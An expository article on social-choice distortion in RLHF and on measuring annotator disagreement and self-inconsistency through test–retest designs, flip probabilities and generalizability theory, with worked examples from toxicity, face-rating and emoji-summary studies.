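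RLHF's guarantee gets worse when the trained model has to stay close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which C is common in the comparison data but very rare in the starting model's output. The fitted reward mostly reflects how A and B do against C, and it ranks B above A because a tiny minority loves B. Training can't make C common without moving too far from the starting model, so it can only favor A or B, and it favors B, which has far lower average utility. In cases like this, distortion grows exponentially with k. The construction depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model produces. How RLHF performs when the two match is an open question.

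*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that a system given its users' group memberships can achieve D(k) for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the system is free to give it to them, that group's distortion approaches 1. In the grant case, knowing which students have low incomes would remove the problem.

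### Losses outside the worst case

Worst-case bounds don't show how much utility a typical system loses. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They found that the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 under their own method. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a set of chatbot comparisons using three simulated types of annotator, which preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. A reward model trained on the pooled labels ordered 89.6% of test pairs as average utility would. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. These losses are much smaller than the bounds allow, but both experiments used simulated choices, and neither involved a minority with very high stakes.

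Reversals can also be too slight to matter much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one-third of people value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium, yet medium summaries win the Borda vote with only 50.3% of their comparisons. With a drift penalty of 0.1, the fitted reward would multiply the odds of a medium summary over a long one by about 1.14, whereas training on average utility would multiply the odds of a long one over a medium one by 28. The pooled model does little harm here beyond failing to learn that long and short summaries have higher average utility.

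*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes the loss through the weight given to each source of training data. At the solution that pooled RLHF reaches, giving a source more weight could still raise or lower average utility, depending on the source. These effects cancel across the dataset. With the best possible weights, the effect would be zero for each source.

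### Average utility as a contested target

All these results count a departure from average utility as a loss, which some people would reject. Aouad and colleagues justify that standard with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If individuals and society both satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, and society respects unanimous preferences, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't show that the weights should be equal, or how to put two people's utilities on the same scale.

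Shirali and colleagues argue instead from the fact that adding a constant to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices. Suppose one person values A at 1 and B at 0, and another values A at 0 and B at 2. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person ranks the options equally. Adding 5 to the first person's utilities makes B the better option under this rule, while adding 5 to the second person's makes A better. The difference between the options' average utilities is the same in all three cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums avoid this dependence on arbitrary constants. Their proof is a good reason to think that comparisons can't support a worst-off rule, but it doesn't make such a rule wrong. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker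 might give disadvantaged people more weight.

Distortion depends on where zero utility is set, because it is a ratio. In the grant example, adding 1 to everyone's utility for every answer changes no choices and no differences in utility, but the ratio falls from 2.5 (0.20 to 0.08) to 1.11 (1.20 to 1.08). The claim that a method loses 60% of the achievable utility therefore depends on the choice of zero, although the method picks the answer with the lower average under any choice.

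Average utility can also give a few people great influence. If 1% of users gain 100 from a response and everyone else loses 1, the average favours it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", and they think Borda's compression of extreme utilities does harm in some settings and helps in others. The compression hurts the students who need the grant, but it would help if the 1% were fanatics. A count of choices can't distinguish the two groups.

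## Asking the same person twice

In a test–retest design, the same person answers the same item at least twice. This lets researchers estimate how much of the variation in pooled answers comes from individual error and how much from disagreement between people. If annotators often switch their answers when they see a comparison again, much of the variation lies within each person. If they repeat their earlier choices but still disagree with one another, most of it lies between people.

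### Two disagreement rates

Let P be a person's chance of choosing A on a randomly selected occasion, and let m be the mean of P across people, which is the pooled share. The variance of P is the mean of P² minus m², and the mean of P(1 − P) is m minus the mean of P². Adding the two cancels the mean of P²:

m(1 − m) = mean of P(1 − P) + variance of P.

The left-hand side is the total variance of a single answer, and the terms on the right are its within-person and between-person parts.

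Nobody can observe P, but a study can count disagreements. Two people drawn at random disagree if the first chooses A and the second B, or the reverse, which happens at a rate of 2m(1 − m). One person answering twice disagrees with themselves at a rate of 2P(1 − P), so the average self-disagreement rate is twice the mean of P(1 − P), provided that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. It follows that

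between-person share of variance = 1 − (self-disagreement rate / disagreement rate between people).

The formula separates populations that look the same when pooled:

| Population with a 70% pooled share | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Between-person share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone chooses A 70% of the time | 58% | 58% | 0% |
| Half choose A 90% of the time, half toss a coin | 58% | 66% | 19% |
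| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 58% | 100% | 100% |

In the 67.3% example that illustrated Thurstone's law, A's average lead in utility is 1, the between-person variance is 4 and the within-person variance is 1. Two random people agree 56.0% of the time, while one person asked twice gives the same answer 81.5% of the time. If everyone shared one view and the whole variance of 5 came from error, a person asked twice would also give the same answer 56.0% of the time, because their first answer would predict their second no better than a stranger's would.

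Retesting 100 people would easily distinguish these two populations, since sampling error would move the self-agreement rate by only about 8 points either way. The estimated between-person share would be less precise. Its true value in the mixed population is 1 − 18.5/44.0, or 58%, but estimates from 100 people would typically fall between 41% and 75%.

### Why 58% and 80% are both right

Disagreement between people makes up 80% of the variance in the mixed population on the utility scale, but 58% in the answers. The two figures differ because a choice records only which option a person favours. Someone who values A by 3 more than B and someone who values it by 6 more both choose A almost every time, so their answers barely reflect the large difference in their tastes. Error can have a large effect on the answers of people who are nearly indifferent, because a small fluctuation can switch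 their choice from A to B.

The two figures are also correlations, 0.58 between one person's two answers and 0.80 between the utility differences behind those answers. The first measures how well one choice predicts the next, and the second is used to describe how much people's tastes differ.

The 58% also depends on how popular A is. If A's average lead were 4 instead of 1, with the same variances, the pooled share would be 96.3% and the between-person share of the variance in the answers would fall to 45%. The figure on the utility scale would still be 80%.

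Converting the answers to the utility scale requires a model. If individual error and tastes are both normally distributed, the pooled share and the self-agreement rate imply that A's average lead equals one standard deviation of a person's error, and that the standard deviation of tastes is twice that of the error. Without the normality assumption, two answers per person determine only the mean and variance of P.

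The pooled share and self-agreement do not always show whether some people prefer B. In the middle row of the table, half the people choose A 90% of the time and half choose at random, so nobody prefers B. If instead 80% of people chose A 80% of the time and the other 20% chose it 30% of the time, the pooled share would still be 70% and self-agreement would still be 66%, but a fifth of the population would prefer B. A third answer from each person would distinguish the two populations, but the difference would be small. People would choose B all three times in 6.3% of cases in the first population and 7.5% in the second.

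### Flip probabilities in content moderation

Repeated labels were used earlier to test classifiers that flag toxic comments. Developers usually compare such a classifier with the majority label for each comment, which ignores everyone who disagreed with the majority. Comparing it with every individual label would count people's slips as well as their opinions. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to remove only the slips. They defined an annotator's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labelled an item repeatedly and attentively, with no memory of earlier answers. The flip probability, f, is the chance that a given label differs from the annotator's primary label.

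With two possible labels, an annotator disagrees with themselves when exactly one of two answers is a flip. The self-disagreement rate r is therefore 2f(1 − f), and solving for f gives

f = [1 − √(1 − 2r)] / 2.

If everyone has the same flip probability f, and the observed share of labels for A is m, the share of people whose primary label is A is (m − f)/(1 − 2f). This formula gives the correct share for both of the original 70% populations. In the noisy one, r is 0.42 and f is 0.3, so the corrected share is 100%. In the divided one, nobody flips, so the share stays at 70%.

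The correction is approximate because real annotators don't all flip equally often. In the 67.3% example, it gives 71.7%, but 69.1% of people actually lean towards A. People who lean towards B are closer to indifference on average, so they flip more often, and the formula wrongly counts some of their flips as support for A.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, which included 100,696 repeated labels. Very few comments had more than two labels from the same person, so the researchers grouped comments by the share of annotators who chose a label, in bands of five percentage points, and estimated one flip probability for each band. In the band from 55% to 60%, annotators disagreed with themselves 29.1% of the time, which implies a flip probability of 17.6%. If six of ten annotators called a comment toxic, the correction raises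 the toxic share of the primary labels from 60% to 65%.

That is a small change given how often people changed their answers. Two random annotators would disagree about such a comment 48% of the time, so a self-disagreement rate of 29.1% implies that roughly 60% of the variance was within-person. Much of this variance cancels out in the share of people who call a comment toxic, because some who consider it toxic say it isn't and some who consider it harmless say it's toxic.

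For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues proposed a fallback based on methods used to recommend films from other viewers' ratings. A singular value decomposition finds patterns shared by groups of annotators and predicts each person's labels from them. The analyst then treats the prediction errors as flips. This method uses linked answers to different items, but assumes that any answer the shared patterns can't predict is a slip. A person with unusual but firm opinions would appear to flip often.

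The fallback's accuracy was uneven where the researchers could check it against repeated labels. On the toxicity data, it gave an average flip probability of 16.3%, compared with 12.2% from repeated labels. On a dataset of adult-content ratings, it gave 22.6%, compared with 5.4% from repeated labels. The 16.3% came from the prediction error on the data used for fitting, which analysts normally avoid because it is too optimistic. The error on held-out data was 22.2%, even further from the repeated-label estimate.

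On the toxicity task, the correction lowered the ROC AUC of a model that the researchers trained from 0.973 to 0.726. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The best-known result, a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, compares two different classifiers. The 0.95 is the best published model's score against majority labels, while the 0.73 is the corrected score of an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label and so would score 1 without the correction.

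Most of the fall remains after slips are removed. The imaginary classifier scored 0.697 against all the raw labels and 0.734 after the estimated flips were removed. By this estimate, stable disagreement limits any classifier that must give everyone the same verdict to a low score. The result was very different for sorting everyday objects in photographs, where the imaginary classifier's accuracy was 90.1% against raw labels and 91.1% after correction.

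To test the correction, the researchers used 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, and treated that person's most common answer as the primary label. The estimated flip probability was 11.2%, close to the observed 10.1%. But the correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy between single labels and primary labels, and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC.

The method also assumes that each annotator has one right answer for each item. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a person who wavers might accept either decision, in which case counting one as an error makes the classifier look worse than its users would find it.

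### How often annotators agree with themselves

Few researchers publish self-agreement rates. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported one. Many papers in the archive have no annotators, so the rate of omission is lower than these figures suggest. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation. The papers that gave a reason for repeating items usually cited quality control, and none considered that a person's inconsistency might be informative.

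They then ran their own retest, in which 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 items for each of four tasks and labelled them all again two weeks later. The tasks were to judge whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a phrase referred to something. The last column below shows the result of applying the variance formula to their average agreement rates.

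| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Implied between-person share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 15% |
| Whether a sentence follows | 58.6% | 72.6% | 34% |
| Whether a phrase refers | 76.2% | 80.5% | 18% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 23% |

On these figures, more than three-quarters of the variation came from people changing their own answers. This is surprising for offensive language, where researchers might expect most disagreement to reflect differences in values. However, Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the rates don't describe an ordinary dataset. Sixteen people are also too few to estimate the differences between tasks precisely.

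Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two agreement rates to work out why people disagree. They proposed that an item is subjective if people differ from each other but answer consistently, and ambiguous or difficult if they also contradict themselves. Two researchers then sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their categories had no significant relationship with the agreement rates. The two researchers often disagreed about the categories, so it is unclear whether the theory or the sorting was at fault. A person may also change their answer because they were inattentive or because both answers seemed equally good, and the self-agreement rate is the same in either case.

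Retests of choices between AI responses seem to be uncommon. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. The 68% self-agreement reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is therefore useful despite the study's small size. Two random people disagree about a two-way choice at most half the time on average, so a self-disagreement rate of 32% means that at least 64% of the variance was within-person, however often participants disagreed with each other. With only 75 repeated comparisons, self-agreement could plausibly be as high as 79%, which would lower that minimum to about 43%.

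Asking someone to judge the same responses twice tests their consistency only if the question stays the same. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight annotators judge pairs of AI responses in two rounds. The annotators rated overall similarity in the first round, then rated similarity in meaning and form separately in the second. Comparing the rounds helps explain what people mean by similarity, but a different score in the second round doesn't show that an annotator was inconsistent.

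### Near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets: the scores for chatbot responses in PRISM and the harm ratings that 100 people gave to prompts in PluriHarms. They used a text-similarity program to find pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated an identical prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more on the 100-point scale. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

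These percentages are not self-disagreement rates, because many of the pairs were not repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical responses. In the others, the annotator may have liked one response more than the other. The percentage also depends on which pairs are counted. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 55% were inconsistent.

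The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that one prompt deserved a higher harm rating than the other in four of the pairs. In one of these, one prompt was about how a school records grades and the other was about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 93 to a question about finding weaknesses in an app as a security researcher would, and 12 to much the same question from someone studying penetration testing. This is good evidence that wording affects ratings, but it doesn't show how often people would rate the same prompt differently a second time.

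The researchers sorted 44 exact repeats in PRISM by cause. In each, the same person had scored the same response to the same prompt from the same AI model more than once. These repeats were selected for inconsistency, so they can't show how often exact repeats agree, but they do show that large reversals happen. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 once and 15 another time. Another scored a response that merely repeated the prompt 47 and later 1, which suggests inattention the first time.

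The researchers' explanations for the 44 cases depend partly on their coding rules. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so that criterion largely determined the result. They acknowledge that a very unstable preference and no preference at all could produce the same scores.

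Repeating ratings also tests a different kind of consistency from repeating comparisons. An annotator who scores two responses 80 and 40 one day and 60 and 20 the next has changed both ratings by 20 points but still prefers the same response. If the scores are 62 and 60, a three-point change in one rating can reverse the preference. A 15-point threshold therefore can't be converted into a rate of reversed choices.

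Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of harm prompts, but they didn't use retests to measure inconsistency either. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated how much the annotator's ratings varied across prompts. They divided this by the variance of random selections from the same annotator's ratings and treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. But an annotator who rates a mild privacy question 5 and a dangerous one 95 may get a high ratio for drawing a sensible distinction, while one who rates every privacy prompt 90 gets a ratio of zero.

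A simulation drew five annotators for each prompt. The majority verdict flipped on 17 prompts when it drew only people with low ratios, and on 11 when it drew only people with high ratios. The paper doesn't show how the 18.6% follows from these counts. The result still suggests that harm verdicts depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but it is only weak evidence that the excluded annotators were making errors.

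### Memory and delay

The variance formula holds only if a person's second answer doesn't depend on their first. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, they look more consistent than they are. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, the pooled share is 67.3%, and 30% of people repeat their earlier choice from memory. Self-disagreement falls from 44.0% to 30.8%, and the formula wrongly attributes 30% of the variance to differences between people.

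A longer delay gives people more time to forget. In the review by Abercrombie and colleagues, most papers that made the interval clear repeated items within the same session. The review also describes two studies that compared delays. In one, people matched words between translated sentences, and their self-agreement fell steadily as the delay increased from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, people's ratings became less consistent as the delay grew from a few minutes to a few days.

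Neither study can show how much of the decline was due to forgetting, because people's views also have time to change. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert annotate three Sumerian myths three times each, five weeks to ten months apart. The expert divided each text into segments and labelled every segment with one of seven functions. Agreement between the repeated annotations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. The delay can't explain the difference between the two scores either, because the boundaries and labels came from the same sessions. This is one person doing an unusual task, but it shows that the stability of an annotator's answers can depend heavily on what they are judging.

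The right delay before asking again depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to correct slips might wait only a day or two, because most opinions would not change in that time. One who wants to know whether a preference will last for the life of a product needs to wait months and should count real changes of mind as part of the result. Using several delays helps to distinguish forgetting from changing views. If agreement drops quickly and then levels off, the drop probably reflects fading memory, whereas a continuing decline suggests that views are changing.

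Participants also drop out during long delays. Of the 30 crowdworkers who began the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. If people who return are more careful than those who drop out, a retest will overstate the self-agreement of the original group.

### Order and learning

The order of the two responses also matters. If all annotators pick whichever response comes first, and half of them see A first, the pooled share choosing A is 50%. If the retest keeps each person's original order, everyone repeats their choice, and the formula attributes all the variance to stable differences in taste. If the retest reverses the order, everyone switches, and the formula gives a between-person share of −100%, an impossible value that reveals a problem. Choosing the order at random each time gives the correct share, 0%.

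Real annotators are less extreme, but position can still bias some of their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing the same pair in both orders to detect people who answer with little effort. Repeating some pairs in the original order and others in reverse would show how much of the apparent consistency comes from position.

People may also learn between rounds. They might come to understand the instructions better, or discover from another item that a type of answer they had trusted is often wrong. If each person's chance of choosing A stays the same, switches from A to B should be about as common as switches from B to A. Among 100 people in the 67.3% example, about nine would switch in each direction. If 16 switched to A and two to B, the population's answers would have shifted toward A, and it would be a mistake to count all 18 switches as random error.

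This check misses learning that only makes people more consistent, such as the practice effect Thurstone described. A third round can help detect it. If the delays between rounds are similar and annotators agree with themselves more between the second and third rounds than between the first and second, they have probably become more consistent. The increase could also come from memory, since by the third round they have already seen each item twice.

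### The number of repeats

For routine annotation, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at $0.50 per rating, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings, which cost $250. If those ratings were comparisons and about three-quarters of the repeats matched, the overall self-agreement rate would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points.

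Estimating one person's consistency takes more data. Ghafouri and colleagues put the minimum at 15–20 repeats per annotator, but with 20 repeats, a person whose true self-agreement is 75% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%. The 16 people in Abercrombie and colleagues' study scored only between 67.5% and 81.5%, and part of that spread was probably chance, even though each person repeated 200 items. Twenty repeats may be enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators reliably.

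A few repeats per person can give a good estimate of how unstable answers are across the whole group. Finding out whether the instability comes from particular people, items or days requires a crossed design, in which the same people answer the same items on several occasions.

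## Splitting variance across people, items and occasions

The standard method for analysing a crossed design is generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. It treats each rating as one of many the study could equally well have used, such as another person's rating or the same person's rating a week later, and estimates how much the result depends on which one the study collected.

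### The crossed model

Let y(i, j, t) be the score that person i gives item j on occasion t. The crossed model is

y(i, j, t) = μ + a(j) + c(i) + d(i, j) + o(t) + f(i, t) + g(j, t) + e(i, j, t),

where μ is the overall mean and every other term averages zero. The variance of each term is a variance component. The last column below gives each component's share of the total in an experiment by Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, in which about 30 people rated the attractiveness of 77 faces from 1 to 7 and rated them all again a week later.

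| Term | Meaning | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item, a(j) | How far the item's average is above or below the overall mean | 34.0% |
| Person, c(i) | How generous the person is with scores in general | 12.6% |
| Person by item, d(i, j) | The person's lasting taste for this item, after allowing for their generosity | 32.7% |
| Occasion, o(t) | A shift that affects everyone in one session | 0.0% |
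| Person by occasion, f(i, t) | A person's generous or harsh day | 2.4% |
| Item by occasion, g(j, t) | A shift in everyone's view of one item | 0.0% |
| Residual, e(i, j, t) | Everything else, including slips | 18.2% |

Suppose three chatbot responses have average scores of 3, 4 and 5, and one annotator's long-run scores for them are 5, 6 and 4. The annotator's mean is 5 and the overall mean is 4, so the annotator's generosity, c, is +1. Adding c to the average scores gives 4, 5 and 6, so the annotator's tastes for the three responses are +1, +1 and −2. If the annotator gives the third response a 5 one afternoon, the extra point belongs to the occasion terms or the residual.

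With only one rating from each person for each item, the analyst sees only the sum of d and e. A rating one point below the value predicted from the item and the person could reflect a taste of −1 and no slip, or a taste of −2 and a slip of +1. Adding more people or items doesn't help separate them, because each new pairing of person and item adds another unknown taste and another unknown slip.

A second rating separates taste (d) from error (e), because d is the same both times and e is not. In Hönekopp's data, the residual variance is 0.387 after everyone's general shifts between sessions are removed. Averaging a person's two ratings of a face halves that to 0.194. The averages have a variance of 0.888 once the item and person effects are removed, and subtracting 0.194 leaves 0.694 for taste. If each person had rated each face only once, taste and error would have appeared as a single residual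 of 1.08, about half of the total variance, and nearly two-thirds of that apparent noise would have been taste that lasted at least a week.

### The version for comparisons

For pairwise choices, the corresponding model is a logistic mixed model. It extends Bradley–Terry by giving each person their own deviation from each item's shared score s:

log-odds that person i chooses A over B = [s(A) − s(B)] + [d(i, A) − d(i, B)].

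The analyst estimates how much the deviations vary across people. Generosity cancels, as it does in Thurstone's model, so it has no term, but taste for a particular item does not cancel. If A's shared score is 1 higher than B's, a person with average tastes chooses A 73% of the time, however generous they are. Someone whose own deviation for A is 2 lower than their deviation for B chooses A only 27% of the time.

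The logistic curve supplies the within-person noise, with a variance fixed at about 3.3, so the model measures taste in units of that noise. One comparison from each person isn't enough to separate taste from noise, but comparisons of A with C, D and E by the same person help, because d(i, A) affects all of them. This assumes that a person's taste for A doesn't depend on what A is compared with, and the comparisons still need to come from different occasions.

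Rasch measurement uses a similar equation for ratings. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies it to social media comments that people and language models rated for hatefulness on ten survey questions. The log-odds of choosing one answer category over the milder one below it equal the comment's hatefulness, minus the question's difficulty, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for that category. A severe rather than lenient rater here is one who is reluctant to call anything hateful. Severity, like generosity, would cancel if the same rater compared two comments.

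The basic model has no term for a rater who finds one particular comment especially offensive, so it treats that reaction as random error. Sachdeva and Boudol add terms for how each rater treats each question. Estimating these terms doesn't require anyone to rate the same comment twice, because each rater answers the same question about many comments, and those answers serve as repeats. They found that language models applied a much higher threshold than people to the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, relative to the milder questions. A single severity figure for each rater would have missed this. The same approach can detect an annotator's preference for a category of responses, such as long ones, but not for an individual response.

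### Shared and private taste in faces

Hönekopp ran his experiments because he thought psychologists had overstated how much people agree about faces. They usually reported Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how closely one panel's average scores would match those of another panel of the same size. Alpha rises with the size of the panel, so 80 people whose ratings correlate at 0.10 still produce an alpha of 0.90. In Hönekopp's first experiment, alpha was 0.95, although two people's ratings correlated at 0.40 on average. A pooled reward model's scores could likewise be reliable, in that a second crowd would reproduce them, even if the people in each crowd disagreed with one another.

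A correlation of 0.40 between different people's ratings doesn't show that taste is mostly private. People's ratings correlated at 0.74 with their own ratings a week later, and if that figure had also been 0.40, all the lasting variation would have been shared. Hönekopp therefore compared the variance components directly. He calculated the private share by dividing the person-by-item component by the sum of the person-by-item and item components. A second version also counts differences in people's average ratings as private taste.

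| Experiment | Item | Person by item | Person | Private share | Private share, counting people's averages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 77 white faces, about 30 white raters | 34.0% | 32.7% | 12.6% | 49% | 57% |
| 60 Asian, Black and white faces, 31 raters from the same groups | 26.3% | 33.3% | 15.2% | 56% | 65% |
| 54 white faces, 100 students | 32.9% | 25.8% | 18.5% | 44% | 57% |

In all three experiments, private taste mattered about as much as shared taste. In the second experiment, one person ranked the face with the highest average score first, while another ranked it 30th out of 60. Hönekopp had no way to calculate confidence intervals for the private shares, so the differences between experiments could be due to chance.

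The shares also depend on which faces people see. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the faces with middling average scores, the private share rose to 84%. With only the most and least attractive faces, it fell to 35%. The taste component was similar in both sets (0.64 and 0.68), but the item component was 0.13 in the first and 1.26 in the second. A dataset that compares responses of similar quality should therefore show a high private share even if its annotators' tastes vary no more than those of other annotators. It is safer to compare datasets by their variance components than by their shares, provided both use the same scale.

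Other studies show that agreement depends on which trait people judge. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, judgments of the gender of unfamiliar faces had a correlation of 0.79 between people and 0.87 between the same person's repeated judgments. For dominance, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.62. Dividing the first correlation by the second puts the shared part of the stable variation at about 91% for gender and 60% for dominance. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* similarly finds more shared than private variance for masculinity, and the reverse for trustworthiness. It also finds more shared variance when people answer yes or no than when they use a multi-point scale, so the response format can change the apparent amount of disagreement.

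*Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes* (Germine, Russell and colleagues, 2015) is a much larger study, with more than 35,000 visitors to its website. Medical News Today reports the result as about 50% agreement and 50% disagreement between an individual and others. This is a different measure from Hönekopp's even split, because Germine and colleagues squared the correlations between people and within people before dividing the first by the second. Under the crossed model, the unsquared ratio gives the shared part of the stable variance. In Hönekopp's first experiment, that ratio is 0.40/0.74, or 54%, and squaring both numbers first would reduce it to 29%. A squared figure of 50% therefore corresponds to roughly 70% shared taste on Hönekopp's measure. Germine and colleagues also compared twins to find out where private taste comes from, and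 attributed it mostly to each person's own experience.

### Whether a person's average counts as taste

Hönekopp gave two versions of the private share because researchers disagree about what a rater's low average means. Someone who rates every face two points lower than other people do may simply use the scale differently. Cronbach took this view in 1955 and would leave such differences out. Or the person may really find the faces less attractive, as David Kenny argued in 1994. In that case, two people could rank a set of potential dates identically, but only one of them would want to go out with the favourite.

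To test this, Hönekopp timed the ratings in his third experiment. People looked longer at faces with higher average scores, so people who give higher ratings because they like the faces more should also look longer. People's average ratings did correlate with their looking times, but only weakly, between 0.23 and 0.31. Hönekopp concluded that people's averages reflect at least some real differences in liking. The evidence is suggestive, but people who take the task more slowly might also score more generously for reasons unrelated to liking.

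The twin study *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* finds that genes have a substantial influence on how highly a person rates images overall, but only a small influence on which images they prefer. A person's average rating therefore doesn't depend only on the session. It could still reflect how they use the scale rather than how much they like the images, since genes can influence both. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* cautiously counts only the person-by-item component as private taste.

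Comparisons avoid the dispute by removing each person's average rating. This is useful if the averages reflect how people use the scale, but it loses information if they reflect how much people like the responses. Two annotators may both prefer A to B even if one thinks both responses are good and the other would not want to receive either.

### When stable differences count as noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide variation in much the same way in their book *Noise* (2021), but they call all of it noise. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives an example of each of their three types:

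- Level noise is a difference in people's averages, as when some courts sentence bank robbers more harshly than others. In the crossed model, this is the person component.
- Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to specific cases, as when underwriters quote different prices for the same insurance policy. This corresponds to the person-by-item component.
- Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. It covers the person-by-occasion component and the random part of the residual.

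Only occasion noise is within-person noise. Kahneman and his co-authors also count stable differences between people as noise, because they are concerned with professional decisions where people ought to reach the same answer. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that noise is "the unwanted variability in professional judgments" and that variability is sometimes desirable. He pointed out that if two doctors make different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong.

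A variance component therefore can't show whether a difference is an error. Private taste in Hönekopp's sense and an underwriter's pattern noise are the same term in the same model. An annotation project may contain both errors and differences of taste. If one annotator consistently accepts a type of faulty proof that others reject, the developer should still correct the label, but if the same annotator consistently prefers a drier tone, there may be nothing to correct.

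### An emoji study without repeats

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) analyses data in which eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences, using one to five emojis per sentence. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5. The largest share of the variance, 32.6%, was residual, and the analysis does not separate its sources. Differences between the annotators' averages, which ranged from 2.86 to 4.35, made up 29.1%, the interaction between annotators and sentences 22.9%, and the sentences themselves 7.3%. The remaining 8.1% presumably belongs to the two interactions that involve the models, which the analysis treats as fixed.

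The 32.6% that Sadab and Sakhawat describe as residual noise also includes any lasting preference an annotator has for a particular summary, because each annotator rated each summary only once. The items in their interaction are sentences, not summaries, so the 22.9% shows only that some annotators gave higher scores to all the summaries written for certain sentences.

This matters more for comparisons than for ratings. If an annotator had to choose between two summaries of the same sentence, the annotator's generosity, the sentence's own effect and the annotator's reaction to the sentence would all cancel out. These three account for 59.3% of the variance, and the residual makes up four-fifths of the rest. The study therefore shows that the annotators used the scale very differently, but it largely leaves open how much they disagreed about which summary was better and how inconsistent they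 were.

The annotators did have some stable differences in taste. One annotator's ratings rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji and another's by 0.09, while the third's showed no clear trend. The analysis could detect these differences without repeat ratings because the number of emojis is a general feature of the summaries, so its effect could be estimated across hundreds of sentences.

Three annotators are also too few to represent Bangla speakers in general. If annotators' averages are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to nearly forty times it. The ranking of the models is equally uncertain. A conventional test, whose results in effect apply only to these three annotators, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, but a test that treats the annotators as a sample from a larger population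 found none.

Sadab and Sakhawat then used the variance components to predict how reliable other designs would be, which generalizability theory calls a decision study. They calculate that a reliable ranking from 290 sentences would take 27 annotators. With three annotators, no number of sentences would be enough, because extra sentences don't average out the annotators' different preferences among the models. The figure of 27 is probably too low. The calculation appears to treat all of the observed spread in the models' average scores as real, although the three annotators' disagreements alone would be expected to produce a spread at least that large. The usual correction would put the real variance between models at zero, and then no number of annotators would be enough.

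### The cost of asking twice

Repeats use up judgments that could have come from new people. Suppose a study wants the average utility difference between two options and can observe each person's difference directly, with some error. Let τ² be the between-person variance and ω² the within-person variance. If the study collects N judgments by asking each person k times, the mean has variance

(k · τ² + ω²) / N.

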